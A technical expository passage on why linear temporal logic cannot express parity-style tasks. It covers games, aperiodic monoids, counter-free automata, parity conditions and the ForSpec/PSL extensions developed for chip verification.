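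- If the left part is short, Duplicator answers so that the other row has a left part of exactly the same length. The right parts are then both long enough for the remaining rounds.
- If the right part is short, Duplicator matches the right part instead.
- If neither is short, Duplicator picks any step that leaves two parts that are not short either. Such a step exists, because a row with at least 2ᵏ − 1 presses has at least twice 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 of them left after one pick.

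Duplicator then plays the left parts against each other and the right parts against each other, and wins both games by the induction hypothesis.

The bound is exact. For k = 3, three rounds cannot distinguish between rows of seven or more presses, but they are enough to tell six from seven. Spoiler picks the middle of the seven, which leaves three on each side. Any answer in the row of six leaves at most two on one side, and Spoiler can use the remaining two rounds to tell that side from three. The corresponding sentence of depth 3 is "some step has, on each side of it, a step that itself has a step on each side", where the inner steps must lie on the same side of the first step as the step they surround. It is true of a row exactly when the row has at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 steps. A sentence of depth 10 can likewise express that a row has at least 1,023 steps.

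Suppose a first-order sentence of depth k ≥ 1 expressed the light-flipping task. It would have the same truth value on rows of length 2ᵏ − 1 and 2ᵏ, but the first length is odd and the second even, so it would be wrong on one of them. The same argument works for infinite runs in which the robot presses the button 2ᵏ − 1 or 2ᵏ times and then never again. The two runs have the same tail after the last press, and whenever Spoiler picks a step there, Duplicator picks the matching step in the other run.

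The game gives only a loose bound for LTL. A formula with temporal operators nested n deep translates into a first-order sentence of depth at most 2n + 1, so it cannot separate rows of 2²ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 or more presses. For n = 3 that threshold is 127, whereas the direct argument of Boker and colleagues shows that the formula cannot separate rows longer than 3. The bounds differ because first-order logic can reach a high threshold by repeatedly splitting a row in half, while LTL without past operators starts at the front and needs more nesting to move further along.

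### From the game to star-free expressions and aperiodic monoids

The game also yields two of the translations that make up the theorem. Two words are in the same k-class if they satisfy the same first-order sentences of depth at most k. There are finitely many k-classes because there are finitely many sentences of each depth, up to equivalence.

Bojańczyk builds star-free expressions for the classes one level at a time. After Spoiler's first pick, the game splits into one game on what comes before the chosen step and one on what comes after. The (k + 1)-class of a word therefore depends only on which combinations of three things occur in it: the k-class of the part before some step, the letter at that step, and the k-class of the part after it. For k-classes L and K and a letter a, the words that contain the combination (L, a, K) form the concatenation `L a K`. Every (k + 1)-class is a combination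 of such sets with "and" and "not". The construction starts at k = 0 with a single class, the set of all words, which is `∅ᶜ`. At k = 1 it produces `∅ᶜ a ∅ᶜ`, "some press occurs", and its complement. No step uses the star, but the expressions grow very fast because each level can have exponentially more classes than the one below.

The converse translation, from star-free expressions to first-order logic, is simple. A word belongs to the concatenation of two languages if it splits into a prefix in the first language and a suffix in the second. A first-order sentence can express this by quantifying over the position of the split and restricting every other variable to one side of it.

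If `u` and `u′` are in the same k-class, and so are `v` and `v′`, then `uv` and `u′v′` are too, because Duplicator can play the two games side by side. The k-classes therefore form a finite monoid under concatenation, and it recognises every language that a sentence of depth k defines. Bojańczyk then extends the result about rows of presses from single letters to arbitrary words, so repeating any word 2ᵏ − 1 times gives the same k-class as repeating it 2ᵏ times. The powers of every element in the monoid are therefore constant from the power 2ᵏ − 1 onwards, which means that the monoid is aperiodic.

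Diekert and Gastin also point out a way to exclude parity from the star-free languages without using logic. Every star-free language has a number n beyond which adding one more copy of a repeated block doesn't change whether a word belongs to the language. A single letter has such a number, and complements and unions preserve the property. Concatenation preserves it too, but with a larger number. Suppose n works for both languages, and take a word in their concatenation with at least 2n + 1 copies of a block in a row. Cutting the word into a part from each language splits at most one copy, so one part keeps at least n whole copies, and another can be added there. The same argument allows a copy to be removed if there are at least 2n + 2. The Kleene star does not preserve the property. The language `(aa)*` contains only the rows with an even number of presses, so one more press always changes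 whether a row belongs, however long the row is.

### Back to LTL, the hard direction

The remaining step is to construct an LTL formula from an aperiodic monoid alone. Following a proof that Thomas Wilke published in 1999, Bojańczyk replaces each letter of a trace with its effect, which turns the trace into a sequence of monoid elements. Whether the trace belongs to the language depends only on the product of these elements, so it is enough to find, for each element m, an LTL formula that is true exactly when the product is m.

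The proof is an induction on the number of elements and, for a fixed number of elements, on how many different letters the traces use. (It works with semigroups, which are monoids that may lack a neutral element, because the smaller structures that turn up along the way may not have one.)

If only one letter c occurs, a trace of n steps has the product cⁿ. The powers of c stop changing from some exponent N onward, so the product depends only on whether the trace has exactly one step, exactly two, and so on up to N − 1, or at least N. LTL can express each of these conditions with nested "next" operators.

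If there are several letters, consider for each letter c the map that takes x to cx. If this map is the identity for every letter, the product of a trace is its last letter, and LTL can express which letter comes last. Otherwise, fix a letter c whose map is not the identity. This map must send two different elements to the same element. If it did not, it would be a permutation, and its powers would eventually stop changing because, by aperiodicity, the powers of c do. But the identity is the only permutation whose powers eventually stop changing. So the set T of all products cx is smaller than the original set.

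Next, cut the trace into blocks of `c` and blocks of other letters, and join each block of `c` to the block that follows it:

`d e | c c d | c e d | c`

Each block of `c` uses one letter and the other blocks contain no `c`, so both kinds use fewer distinct letters than the whole trace. By the induction hypothesis, LTL formulas can determine their products. Each joined block, such as `c c d`, starts with `c` and is at least two letters long, so its product is in T. The middle of the trace is therefore a sequence of elements of T. Since T is smaller, the induction hypothesis applies again and gives formulas for the product of that sequence. The final step is to substitute the formulas for the blocks into the formulas for the sequence. At most two blocks are left over, one at each end, and separate LTL formulas can cover them.

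For the light-flipping task, the proof fails at exactly the steps that use aperiodicity. Multiplying by s swaps 1 and s, which is a permutation but not the identity, so T is as large as the monoid it came from and the induction makes no progress. In rows of presses, where s is the only letter, its powers alternate between s and 1, so no finite list of lengths is enough.

Diekert and Gastin use a related induction that also covers infinite traces. Instead of T, they take the elements that have both the form cx and the form yc, with a new multiplication under which c is neutral. As before, the new monoid is smaller than the old one if the old one is aperiodic and c is not its neutral element.

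Even when a formula exists, it may be long. Kurucz, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2025) report that Wilke's method turns an automaton into a first-order sentence whose size can be doubly exponential in the size of the automaton. For most tasks, a designer would do better to write a formula directly and use the theorem only to check whether one exists.

### Thresholds, cycles and sets of steps

A fourth proof gives perhaps the best picture of what LTL can do. In *On the expressive power of temporal logic*, Cohen, Perrin and Pin start from a decomposition of aperiodic semigroups into copies of a single three-element monoid. Each copy acts as a memory bit with the instructions "set to 0", "set to 1" and "leave as is". The copies form a chain, in which the instruction to each bit may depend only on the current input and the bits earlier in the chain. Such a chain can check every task on finite runs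 that LTL can express. To check "at least three presses", it needs a few bits that change from 0 to 1 as the presses come in. The light-flipping task needs a bit with the instruction "flip", which means "set to the opposite of the present value". No bit in the chain can do this, because its instruction cannot depend on its own value.

LTL can count up to any fixed threshold, so the common summary "LTL cannot count" is too strong. `F(press ∧ X F press)` requires at least two presses, and combined with "not at least three" it requires exactly two. If the robot's battery allows at most six presses, the light-flipping task becomes "exactly zero, two, four or six presses", which LTL can express. As with the sensor, the nesting has to grow with the bound. LTL cannot count around a cycle, where the count returns to an earlier value and the past presses no longer matter.

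The restriction also applies to tasks that combine order with parity. Tesson and Thérien give several examples, one of which, in the robot's terms, requires an even number of steps in room B after the first press. LTL can pick out the first press. But when a run consists of a press followed only by steps in room B, the task is satisfied exactly when the number of those steps is even, so the game applies as before. Tesson and Thérien describe a logic that adds the missing quantifier, which means "for an even number of steps x" or, more generally, for a number of steps that leaves a given remainder modulo m.

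A designer may not need an exact formula if only two kinds of run can occur, and a formula that accepts all runs of one kind and rejects all runs of the other may be enough. Kurucz and colleagues discuss two languages that first-order logic cannot define: `abab` repeated one or more times, and `baba` repeated one or more times. The formula `press` still separates them, since only runs of the first kind begin with a press. An algorithm can decide for any two regular languages whether a first-order sentence, and hence an LTL formula, separates them. No such formula separates runs with an even number of presses from runs with an odd number. Together they make up all possible runs, so a formula that separated them would express the task exactly.

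Monadic second-order logic can express the task. It extends first-order logic with quantifiers over sets of steps. Bojańczyk uses it to define the words of odd length, and a small change gives an even number of presses. The sentence says that there is a set X of steps such that:

- the first press, if there is one, is in X;
- of any two presses with no press between them, exactly one is in X;
- the last press, if there is one, is not in X.

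The first two conditions force X to contain the odd-numbered presses but not the even-numbered ones, so the third can hold only if the number of presses is even. With a single press the conditions contradict each other, and with none they hold trivially. The set X serves as the automaton's state by recording whether the count so far is odd.

The same technique works for any finite automaton. We can describe an accepting run with one set per state, containing the steps at which the machine is in that state. Around 1960, Trakhtenbrot, Büchi and Elgot independently proved that this logic defines exactly the regular languages. The added power makes sentences much harder to work with, because each quantifier over sets can exponentially increase the size of the machine a sentence translates into. Bojańczyk notes that this growth is unavoidable, since for some sentences with a number of set quantifiers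 proportional to n, the length of the shortest satisfying word is a tower of n exponentials.

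## Alternating between two rooms and other tasks that only look like counting

LTL can express the task of switching rooms at every step, starting in room A and ending in room B, as long as the robot is never in both rooms at once. If A stands for a step in room A and B for a step in room B, the usual regular expression for this task is `(AB)*`. It has a star and matches only runs with an even number of steps, which makes the task look like the one that requires an even number of button presses.

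### Alternation without the star

A run over these two letters fails the task only if it makes at least one of four mistakes: it starts with B, ends with A, contains AA or contains BB. Without AA or BB, the robot switches at every step, and the first and last letters then force the length to be even. Each mistake has a short star-free expression, where `∅ᶜ` again stands for the set of all words. The task is the complement of their union:

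`(B∅ᶜ ∪ ∅ᶜA ∪ ∅ᶜAA∅ᶜ ∪ ∅ᶜBB∅ᶜ)ᶜ`

*From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025) uses the same description to show that first-order logic can define the task.

An LTL formula for finite runs also has to recognise the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define `last` as `¬X true`, which holds only where there is no next step. The task then becomes:

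`inA ∧ G(inA → X inB) ∧ G(inB → (last ∨ X inA))`

On a finite run, `X inB` is false at the last step, so the middle part excludes both AA and a run that ends in room A. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) write the mirror image of this formula with past operators and evaluate it at the last step. Their formula requires the run to end with B, every B to come right after an A, and every A to come right after a B unless it is the first step.

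The task is easier to specify if the robot may stay in a room for several steps. If it is always in one of the two rooms, its visits alternate between A and B, so any run that starts in A and ends in B has an even total number of visits. The formula `inA ∧ F(last ∧ inB)` is therefore enough, although it checks only the first and last steps.

### When both labels can hold at once

We can replace the rooms with two cameras whose fields of view overlap. `camA` is true when camera A sees the robot, and `camB` is true when camera B does. Camera A must see the robot at the first step, camera B at the second, and so on, alternating, and the run must end on one of camera B's turns. At any step, the other camera may see the robot too.

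With the new labels, the earlier formula is too strict. A two-step run in which both cameras see the robot at the first step and only camera B sees it at the second meets the requirement. But `camB` is true at the first step, so the formula also requires `camA` at the second, where it is false.

No other formula works either. If the robot stays in the overlap for the whole run, every step has the same label. The run then meets the requirement exactly when its length is even, which LTL cannot express. This is why De Giacomo and Vardi list alternation, written `(ψ; φ)*`, among the properties that LTLf cannot express, and specify that the two conditions are "not necessarily disjoint". If the conditions exclude each other, LTLf can express the property.

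A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by using a fact about the environment. A step that only one camera sees reveals whose turn it is. If the robot never spends more than three steps in a row in the overlap, at least one of any four consecutive steps reveals the turn, and a formula can check that the gaps between one revealing step and the next have the right lengths. A limit of a hundred steps also works but needs a much longer formula, and with no limit, no formula is long enough.

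### Exactly five visits

LTL can also express "visit room A exactly five times". A visit may last several steps, and two visits are separate if the robot is somewhere else in between. The following formulas require at least k visits:

`V₁ = F inA`

`Vₖ₊₁ = F(inA ∧ F(¬inA ∧ Vₖ))`

"Exactly five visits" is then `V₅ ∧ ¬V₆`, on both finite and infinite runs. If every proposition and operator counts as one symbol, `V₁` has two symbols and each further visit adds seven. The formula for exactly five visits has 69 symbols, and the one for exactly fifty has 699.

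The nesting depth has to grow with the number of visits. Suppose the robot repeats the block "one step in room A, one step in room B" and then leaves for good. By the theorem on repeated blocks, a formula that accepts k visits and rejects k + 1 must have nesting depth at least k. The formula above has depth 2k + 1, so another formula could reduce the depth by about half at most.

Boker and colleagues show that when all steps of a run have the same label, an LTL formula is at most a constant factor larger than a deterministic automaton for the same task. The formula can be exponentially larger than an alternating automaton, which can split into several copies that must all accept. Such an automaton can implement a binary counter with two states per bit, while an LTL formula has to count one step at a time.

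The number of states in a task's automaton doesn't determine whether LTL can express the task. LTL can express "exactly five presses", whose automaton needs seven states, one for each count from zero to five and one for "too many". It can't express "an even number of presses", whose automaton needs only two.

### The parity condition on infinite runs

The parity condition has a misleading name, since it doesn't count events. It gives every step a number called a priority and requires that the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Suppose there are four priorities, marked by the propositions `p0` to `p3`, and exactly one of them is true at each step. For a delivery robot, `p0` could mean that a technician inspects it, `p1` that an alarm sounds, `p2` that it delivers a parcel, and `p3` that none of these happens. The condition is then:

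`GF p0 ∨ (GF p2 ∧ FG ¬p1)`

Either the technician inspects the robot infinitely often, or the robot delivers parcels infinitely often and the alarms stop at some point. The proposition `p3` is missing because a run on which only `p3` occurs infinitely often should fail, and it already makes both alternatives false. With five priorities, the formula becomes:

`GF p0 ∨ (FG ¬p1 ∧ (GF p2 ∨ (FG ¬p3 ∧ GF p4)))`

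The formula's length grows in proportion to the number of priorities. "Even" describes each label's number, which the designer fixes in advance. The designer could replace the numbers with a ranked list of good and bad events without changing the condition. One more alarm never changes the result, unlike in a test for an even number of presses, where every press changes it.

These formulas require the priorities to be visible in the trace. A parity automaton assigns priorities to its own states, and those states can keep a count that the trace doesn't show. So although LTL can express the acceptance rule, parity automata can recognise every omega-regular language, including the sensor condition at even steps.

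Every LTL formula has a normal form that limits nesting in a similar way. In this form, which Boker and colleagues describe, an "always" may contain an "eventually" (`GF`) and an "eventually" may contain an "always" (`FG`), but the two may not alternate a second time. "Until" counts as an "eventually" here. According to *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026), the normal form can be exponentially longer than the original formula. Tools that construct controllers from LTL formulas use it anyway because its components are simple to handle.

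### Testing an automaton

The theorem about aperiodic monoids gives a test for any regular task over finite runs. LTL can express the task if and only if no word, when repeated, moves the task's minimal deterministic automaton round a cycle of two or more states.

The smallest automaton for `(AB)*` has three states: "A next", "B next" and "failed". It starts in "A next", which is the only accepting state, and it never leaves "failed" once it gets there. The table lists the effect of every nonempty word on these states.

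| Word | From "A next" to | From "B next" to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B next | failed |
| B | failed | A next |
| AB | A next | failed |
| BA | failed | B next |
| AA, BB | failed | failed |

Longer words have the same effects as shorter ones. For example, ABA has the same effect as A. Repeating A moves the automaton from "A next" to "B next" and then to "failed", without forming a cycle. Repeating AB returns it to "A next" every time. The automaton visits "B next" halfway through each repetition, but only the states at the end of each repetition matter for the test. The automaton is therefore counter-free.

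With overlapping cameras, we need another letter, C, for a step that both cameras see. C moves the automaton from "A next" to "B next" and back, so repeating C gives a cycle of two states, and no LTL formula can express the task.

The test has to cover strings of several letters as well as single letters. Suppose the robot has to complete an even number of rounds, where a round is AB. The expression is `(ABAB)*`, and the smallest automaton has states 0 to 3, which track the position within the pattern, and a "failed" state. Repeating A or B alone leads to "failed" after at most two steps. But AB moves the automaton from state 0 to state 2, and a second AB moves it back to state 0. LTL can therefore express alternation, but not the requirement that the number of rounds be even.

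*Deciding FO-Rewritability of Regular Languages and Ontology-Mediated Queries in Linear Temporal Logic* (Kurucz, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the test that doesn't require minimising the automaton first. It searches for a reachable state q and a word u such that reading u once from q leads to a state that is not equivalent to q, but repeating u eventually returns the automaton to q. Two states are equivalent if the automaton accepts the same continuations from both. If repeating u returns the automaton to q, it does so within as many repetitions as there are states.

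They also give a test for a stronger logic, in which a formula can check whether a step's number is divisible by a fixed m. This logic can express the alternation of overlapping cameras, because the step number determines whose turn it is. It still cannot express that the number of presses is even. The step number goes up by one whether or not there is a press, so it doesn't determine how many presses there have been.

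### How hard the test is

The words an automaton reads can have up to nⁿ different effects on its n states, which is 27 for three states and ten billion for ten. A search program can extend a word one letter at a time and store only where the current word leads from each state, so it doesn't need to store every effect. It needs memory polynomial in n, but its running time can be exponential.

In 1985 Jacques Stern gave a polynomial-space algorithm for testing whether a finite automaton is counter-free, but left open whether the problem was PSPACE-hard. In *Finite-automaton aperiodicity is PSPACE-complete* (1991), Cho and Huynh proved that it is. A polynomial-time test for counter-freeness would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

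Bernátsky (1997), in *Regular expression star-freeness is PSPACE-complete*, gives another proof based on the same idea. It starts from the problem of deciding whether some word is accepted by every automaton in a collection of small automata, none with a cycle of the forbidden kind. This problem is PSPACE-complete because such automata can jointly check a computation. One tracks the program's state, another tracks the position of the read-write head, and each of the others tracks the contents of one memory cell.

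Bernátsky arranges the automata in a ring and adds a new letter, `#`, which leads from the accepting states of each automaton to the start state of the next. If all the automata accept a word `w`, repeating `w#` moves the combined automaton round the ring from one start state to the next, and this is a forbidden cycle. Conversely, any forbidden cycle yields a word that all the automata accept. To guarantee this, Bernátsky makes the number of automata in the ring prime by adding ones that accept every word. Then, even if a repeated word moves the combined automaton several places at a time, it
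 still visits every automaton in the ring before returning to the first.

Bernátsky shows that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when the input is a regular expression instead of an automaton, even if the expression uses only two letters and nests stars at most two deep. These are worst-case results, and the test takes minutes by hand for automata as small as the ones above.

### From an automaton to a formula

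If an automaton passes the test, a formula exists, but it may be very long. For infinite runs, Boker and colleagues gave the first upper bound with a fixed number of stacked exponentials. They translate a counter-free deterministic automaton with n states into an LTL formula with nesting depth at most doubly exponential in n and length at most triply exponential in n.

Their method first replaces the automaton with a chain of simple machines. Cohen, Perrin and Pin used a similar chain of memory bits, but here a machine may have more than two states. *The Σ-Chain Product* (2026) points out that each machine's input alphabet combines the original letters with the states of all earlier machines, so the alphabets grow quickly along the chain.

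The harder part is describing the chain in LTL, because the chain's state depends on the past, while an LTL formula without past operators has no state and can refer only to the present and future. Boker and colleagues solve this with a generalised "until". Their formula is true if the chain gets from configuration S to configuration T at a point where τ holds, without first passing through configuration B at a point where β holds. For a chain with no machines, this is `¬β U τ`. For longer chains, they build the formula one machine at a time, and each machine roughly squares its length.

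The last step is to express acceptance. The chain visits a configuration only finitely often if it never reaches that configuration, or if it never returns after some visit. The generalised "until" can express both cases. The full formula is a Boolean combination of such conditions, much like the formula for the parity condition.

The result can be far longer than necessary. For endless alternation between two rooms, the automaton has three states, and their bound allows for a formula nested 13,123 deep. A person can write one nested two deep:

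`inA ∧ G(inA → X inB) ∧ G(inB → X inA)`

In 2022, nobody knew whether any automaton requires such long formulas, and no known lower bound grew faster than linearly. There was also no known bound for automata that are not already deterministic and counter-free. If LTL can express the task, an equivalent deterministic, counter-free automaton exists, but Boker and colleagues knew of no limit on its size.

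### Objectives that an agent can achieve without memory

Counter-freeness also matters for how much an agent has to remember. In a game on a graph, the robot chooses the move in some states and its environment chooses in the others. The robot wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the objective. An objective is positional if, whenever the robot can win, it can win with a strategy that depends only on the current state. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic*, by Newman and Plummer, proves that every omega-regular positional objective is counter-free, so LTL can express it.

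The objective of making the total number of presses even is not positional. Suppose the environment either presses the button once or does nothing, and the robot reaches the same state in both cases. The robot then chooses between pressing once and leaving without pressing. It should press only if the environment did, but it can't tell that from the current state.

The proof generalises this example. For each beginning of a run, consider the set of continuations that complete it successfully. Suppose each of two beginnings has a successful continuation that fails after the other beginning. Then there is a game in which both beginnings lead to the same state and the robot needs a different continuation for each, so it needs memory. Therefore, if the objective is positional, one of any two such sets contains the other.

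Suppose we now add copies of a block of steps to the beginning. If the first copy shrinks the set of successful continuations or leaves it unchanged, so does every later copy, and the same holds for growth. The set therefore never returns to an earlier value after changing, so it cannot cycle. Since an omega-regular objective has only finitely many such sets, further copies eventually change nothing. A separate argument covers blocks inside a part of the run that itself repeats forever.

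It follows that for any omega-regular objective that LTL cannot express, there is a game that the robot can win only by remembering part of the past. The converse is false, because some LTL objectives need memory too. For example, `F inA ∧ F inB` requires the robot to visit both rooms at some point. If the rooms connect only through a hall, a robot without memory leaves the hall by the same door every time and never enters the other room. Each half of the formula is positional on its own, so combining positional objectives with "and" can produce one that needs memory.

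Parity objectives are positional for both players if the priorities are visible in the trace. The robot needs no memory to win, and the environment needs none to make the robot fail.

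## Checking computer chips: memory bits and regular expressions added to the logic

In 1997 Intel began to design a specification language for a new model checker, a program that tests whether every trace of a chip design satisfies a formula. LTL was the obvious candidate because tools for it already existed, but Intel's engineers could use their in-house language, FSL, to write many properties that LTL cannot express. Vardi, who joined the project that year, recalls that the team therefore judged LTL too weak for industrial use.

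### Clocks and neighbouring components

A synchronous chip changes its state at the ticks of a clock signal, so one step of a trace can stand for one clock cycle. Many chips have several clocks, and some properties concern only the ticks of one of them. *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, by Eisner and Fisman, describes an operator for such properties, `@`. For example, `(G(high → X ¬high))@write` applies only to the steps where `write` is true, so it means that two consecutive writes never both have high priority, however many steps lie between them.

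The operator shortens formulas but adds no expressive power to LTL, because it can only pick out steps that the trace already distinguishes. If the chip has a slow clock that ticks at exactly the even steps, `G(slow → p)` requires `p` at every even step. If a component has to do something every second cycle and no signal marks those cycles, the requirement is Wolper's even-step condition, which LTL cannot express.

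A second difficulty comes from checking a chip one component at a time, which engineers do because whole designs are too complex. Armoni, Fix and colleagues, in *The ForSpec Temporal Logic*, call this kind of checking a key requirement at Intel. To prove that a component M has the property ψ when it runs alongside its environment E, the engineer looks for an assumption φ such that E satisfies φ and M satisfies `φ → ψ`. The paper reports a 1985 result by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck that LTL cannot always express a strong enough φ.

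Two small components illustrate the problem. A sender raises the signal `ready` at every even step and may or may not raise it at odd steps. A receiver checks the signal only at even steps and sounds an alarm if it is missing. When the two run together, the alarm never sounds. An assumption about `ready` that would prove this must be true of every trace on which `ready` holds at all even steps, since the sender can produce all of them, and false of every other trace, since the receiver would sound the alarm there. The assumption therefore has to express the even-step condition exactly, which LTL cannot do, even though the property to prove is just `G ¬alarm`.

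### Recording a bit in the trace

The simplest repair is to add a proposition that stores what the formula cannot remember. For even steps, this is a clock bit `t`, which starts out true and flips at every step:

`t ∧ G(t ↔ X ¬t)`

The requirement is then `G(t → p)`.

Adding a clock bit does not let a formula express that the number of button presses is even. Suppose the robot presses the button at an even step, does nothing at the next step, repeats this pair of steps k times in total, and then never presses the button again. Every pair has the same labels, including the clock bit. By the theorem on repeated blocks, any formula has the same truth value for k and k + 1 repetitions once k is large enough for that formula, but one of these runs has an even number of presses and the other an odd number.

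This task needs a toggle bit, which flips at each press and otherwise keeps its value. Let `d` mean that the number of presses before the current step is odd:

`¬d ∧ G(press → (X d ↔ ¬d)) ∧ G(¬press → (X d ↔ d))`

The table shows both bits on a run with presses at steps 1, 2 and 5.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `press` | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
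| Clock bit `t` | true | false | true | false | true | false | true |
| Toggle bit `d` | false | false | true | false | false | false | true |

On an infinite run, the total number of presses is finite and even exactly when `FG ¬d` holds. `d` keeps changing if the robot presses forever, and stays true if the robot stops after an odd number of presses. The toggle bit doesn't help with the sensor condition, because when nobody presses the button, `d` is always false and Wolper's proof applies unchanged.

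The warning light in the robot example is a toggle bit. No LTL formula expresses the task of leaving the light as it was, because the trace records the presses but not the light. If the trace included a proposition for the light, the designer could write the task in a few symbols.

The same method works for every regular task. Take a deterministic automaton for the task and add a proposition for each of its states, so that each step records the state before the automaton reads that step. An LTL formula can then require four things:

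- The first step records the starting state.
- Every step records exactly one state.
- If a step records state i and has a label that leads from i to j, the next step, if there is one, records j.
- The recorded run is accepting.

On a finite run, the last condition concerns only the state and label of the last step. On an infinite run, a deterministic parity automaton works, because LTL can express the parity condition once the priorities are visible. The formula needs no deep nesting, and its length depends on the number of transitions. If a trusted part of the system records the states, the last condition is enough, because the first three conditions only check the record.

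This is consistent with the theorem about counter-free automata, because the added propositions change the alphabet. A press with the light off and a press with the light on are now different letters. Repeating the first letter no longer moves the automaton back and forth between "even" and "odd", because the second copy of that letter records the light as off when it should be on, and the automaton rejects the run. The task now resembles alternating between two rooms, which LTL can express.

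### Hiding the bit

An engineer may not want an extra signal in the trace. Quantified LTL allows a formula to introduce the bit itself, with a quantifier over propositions that can change from step to step. Wolper writes the even-step condition this way:

`∃q (q ∧ G(q → X ¬q) ∧ G(¬q → X q) ∧ G(q → p))`

In words, there is a `q` that starts out true and alternates, and `p` holds whenever `q` does. The formula is true or false of a trace that records only `p`. Eisner and Fisman use "for all" instead:

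`∀t ((t ∧ G(t ↔ X ¬t)) → G(t → p))`

The two formulas are equivalent because only one sequence of values starts with true and alternates.

The second version is more practical because a model checker already tests all traces of a design. An engineer can drop the quantifier, add `t` as an input that may take any value at any step, and check the rest as an ordinary LTL formula. Runs on which `t` does not alternate satisfy the implication automatically. Eisner and Fisman point out that this trick fails when "for all" and "there is" alternate inside a formula.

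Those alternations also make satisfiability for quantified LTL nonelementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide it. The hidden propositions work like the sets of steps in monadic second-order logic and can cause the same tower of exponentials. But a designer can express any regular task without alternations, using one block of "there is" quantifiers at the front. Such a block doesn't make satisfiability harder to decide, because one can delete the quantifiers and treat the hidden propositions as ordinary ones.

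### Grammar operators

Wolper preferred to add operators that describe patterns directly. His extended temporal logic (ETL) turns every right-linear grammar into a temporal operator. The rules of such a grammar produce a word from left to right, one letter at a time. The grammar for even steps has two rules:

`V₀ → v₁ V₁`

`V₁ → v₂ V₀`

Starting from V₀, they generate only the infinite word v₁v₂v₁v₂… The corresponding operator takes two formulas, one for each letter. Counting from step 0, it is true if the trace satisfies the formula for v₁ at every even step and the formula for v₂ at every odd step. With `p` for v₁ and `true` for v₂, it expresses the even-step condition.

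The usual operators can be defined the same way. The single rule `V₀ → v₁ V₀` gives "always". Adding a second rule, `V₀ → v₂`, gives Wolper's "until", which is weak because a run may use the first rule forever and never reach v₂. Deciding satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete, as in LTL.

Later authors found ETL awkward to use. Leucker and Sánchez, in *Regular Linear Temporal Logic*, object that it needs infinitely many operators to reach its full power. Henriksen and Thiagarajan (1997), in *Dynamic Linear Time Temporal Logic*, consider a version that uses automata instead of grammars. They complain that, apart from "and", "or" and "not", users can build larger formulas only by nesting one automaton inside another. Their own logic attaches a regular expression to "until" instead.

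Vardi offered Intel a version of ETL and another extension, with fixpoint operators. Intel accepted neither, because its validation engineers typically had only a basic knowledge of automata theory and logic. Another reason, according to Armoni and colleagues, was that a full implementation of ETL would have required complementing Büchi automata, which was still a research problem. In 1998 Avner Landver of Intel asked Vardi about regular expressions, which engineers would find easier. Vardi replied that regular expressions were equivalent to automata on finite words and could replace them.

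### Regular expressions inside a formula

Intel released the resulting language, ForSpec, to its engineers in 2000. Its main addition to LTL is the formula `e triggers φ`, where e is a regular expression whose letters are conditions on single steps. It is true at step i if φ holds at the end of every stretch of the trace that starts at i and matches e. The last step of the match is also the first step of φ. The even-step condition becomes:

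`(true, (true, true)*) triggers p`

The comma means "followed by". The expression matches stretches with an odd number of steps. Those starting at step 0 end at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, where `p` must hold.

A companion operator, `follows by`, requires φ at the end of at least one match. It can express an even number of presses. With `a` for a step with a press and `b` for a step without one, the formula is:

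`((b*, a, b*, a)*, b+) follows by G b`

Some initial part of the run contains an even number of presses and ends with a step that has no press, and no press occurs after that step.

Armoni and colleagues sketch a proof that these operators can express every omega-regular task. The main step is to express that an automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. One regular expression describes the stretches from the start to that state, and another describes those from that state back to itself. The formula requires at least one match of the first expression and requires a match of the second to follow every match of the first, so each visit guarantees another.

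Regular expressions also shorten properties that LTL can already express. Suppose a chip acknowledges a request after four to six cycles and is busy in between, and must then stay busy until it is done. Eisner and Fisman's LTL formula for this contains six nested "next" operators and repeats `busy U done` three times. In ForSpec notation, the same property is:

`G((req, busy{3,5}, ack) triggers (busy U done))`

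Accellera, a standards body for chip design tools, received proposals for a common language from Motorola, Intel, Verisity and IBM. In 2003 it chose IBM's Sugar as the basis for the Property Specification Language (PSL). Vardi, who had worked on ForSpec, says that Accellera chose Sugar for business reasons and that PSL adopted all of ForSpec's main features. PSL became an IEEE standard in 2005. The other IEEE language, SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), also builds on regular expressions. Suffix implication is the counterpart of `triggers` in both languages.

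PSL also has a weaker operator, the closure of a regular expression. Lange studies a slightly more general form of it in *Linear Time Logics Around PSL*. This form is true if every finite beginning of the run can be extended to a finite word that matches the expression. The closure of `(p, true)*` is exactly the even-step condition. But Lange proves that closures combined only with "and", "or" and "not" cannot express `GF p`, one of the simplest LTL formulas. An operator can therefore express Wolper's example and still be far from expressing all omega-regular tasks.

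### What the additions cost

The table compares how hard it is to decide whether any trace satisfies a given formula.

| Language | Satisfiability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | Wolper |
| LTL with grammar operators | PSPACE-complete | Wolper |
| LTL with unrestricted hidden variables | nonelementary | Wolper |
| ForSpec without time windows | PSPACE-complete | Armoni and colleagues |
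| ForSpec with time windows | EXPSPACE-complete | Armoni and colleagues |
| LTL with regular expressions and intersection, as in PSL | EXPSPACE-complete | Lange |
| The same with local variables | EXPSPACE-complete | Eisner and Fisman |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. Features that let a short formula refer to a step exponentially far away raise the complexity to that level, but regular expressions alone do not. For example, the ForSpec time window `next [1000000] p` is short because the number is written in decimal, but it stands for a million "next" operators. Vardi's history gives ForSpec the same complexity as LTL, which matches the earlier paper only for formulas without such windows.

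Intersection, which requires a stretch to match two expressions at once, has a similar effect. In Lange's proof, n propositions form a binary counter that goes up by one at each step. For each bit, a short expression requires the bit to have the same value at the first and last steps of a stretch. Intersecting these expressions with one that allows the counter to restart only once gives an expression that matches exactly the stretches of 2ⁿ + 1 steps. With ten bits, a short formula can compare two steps that are 1,024 apart.

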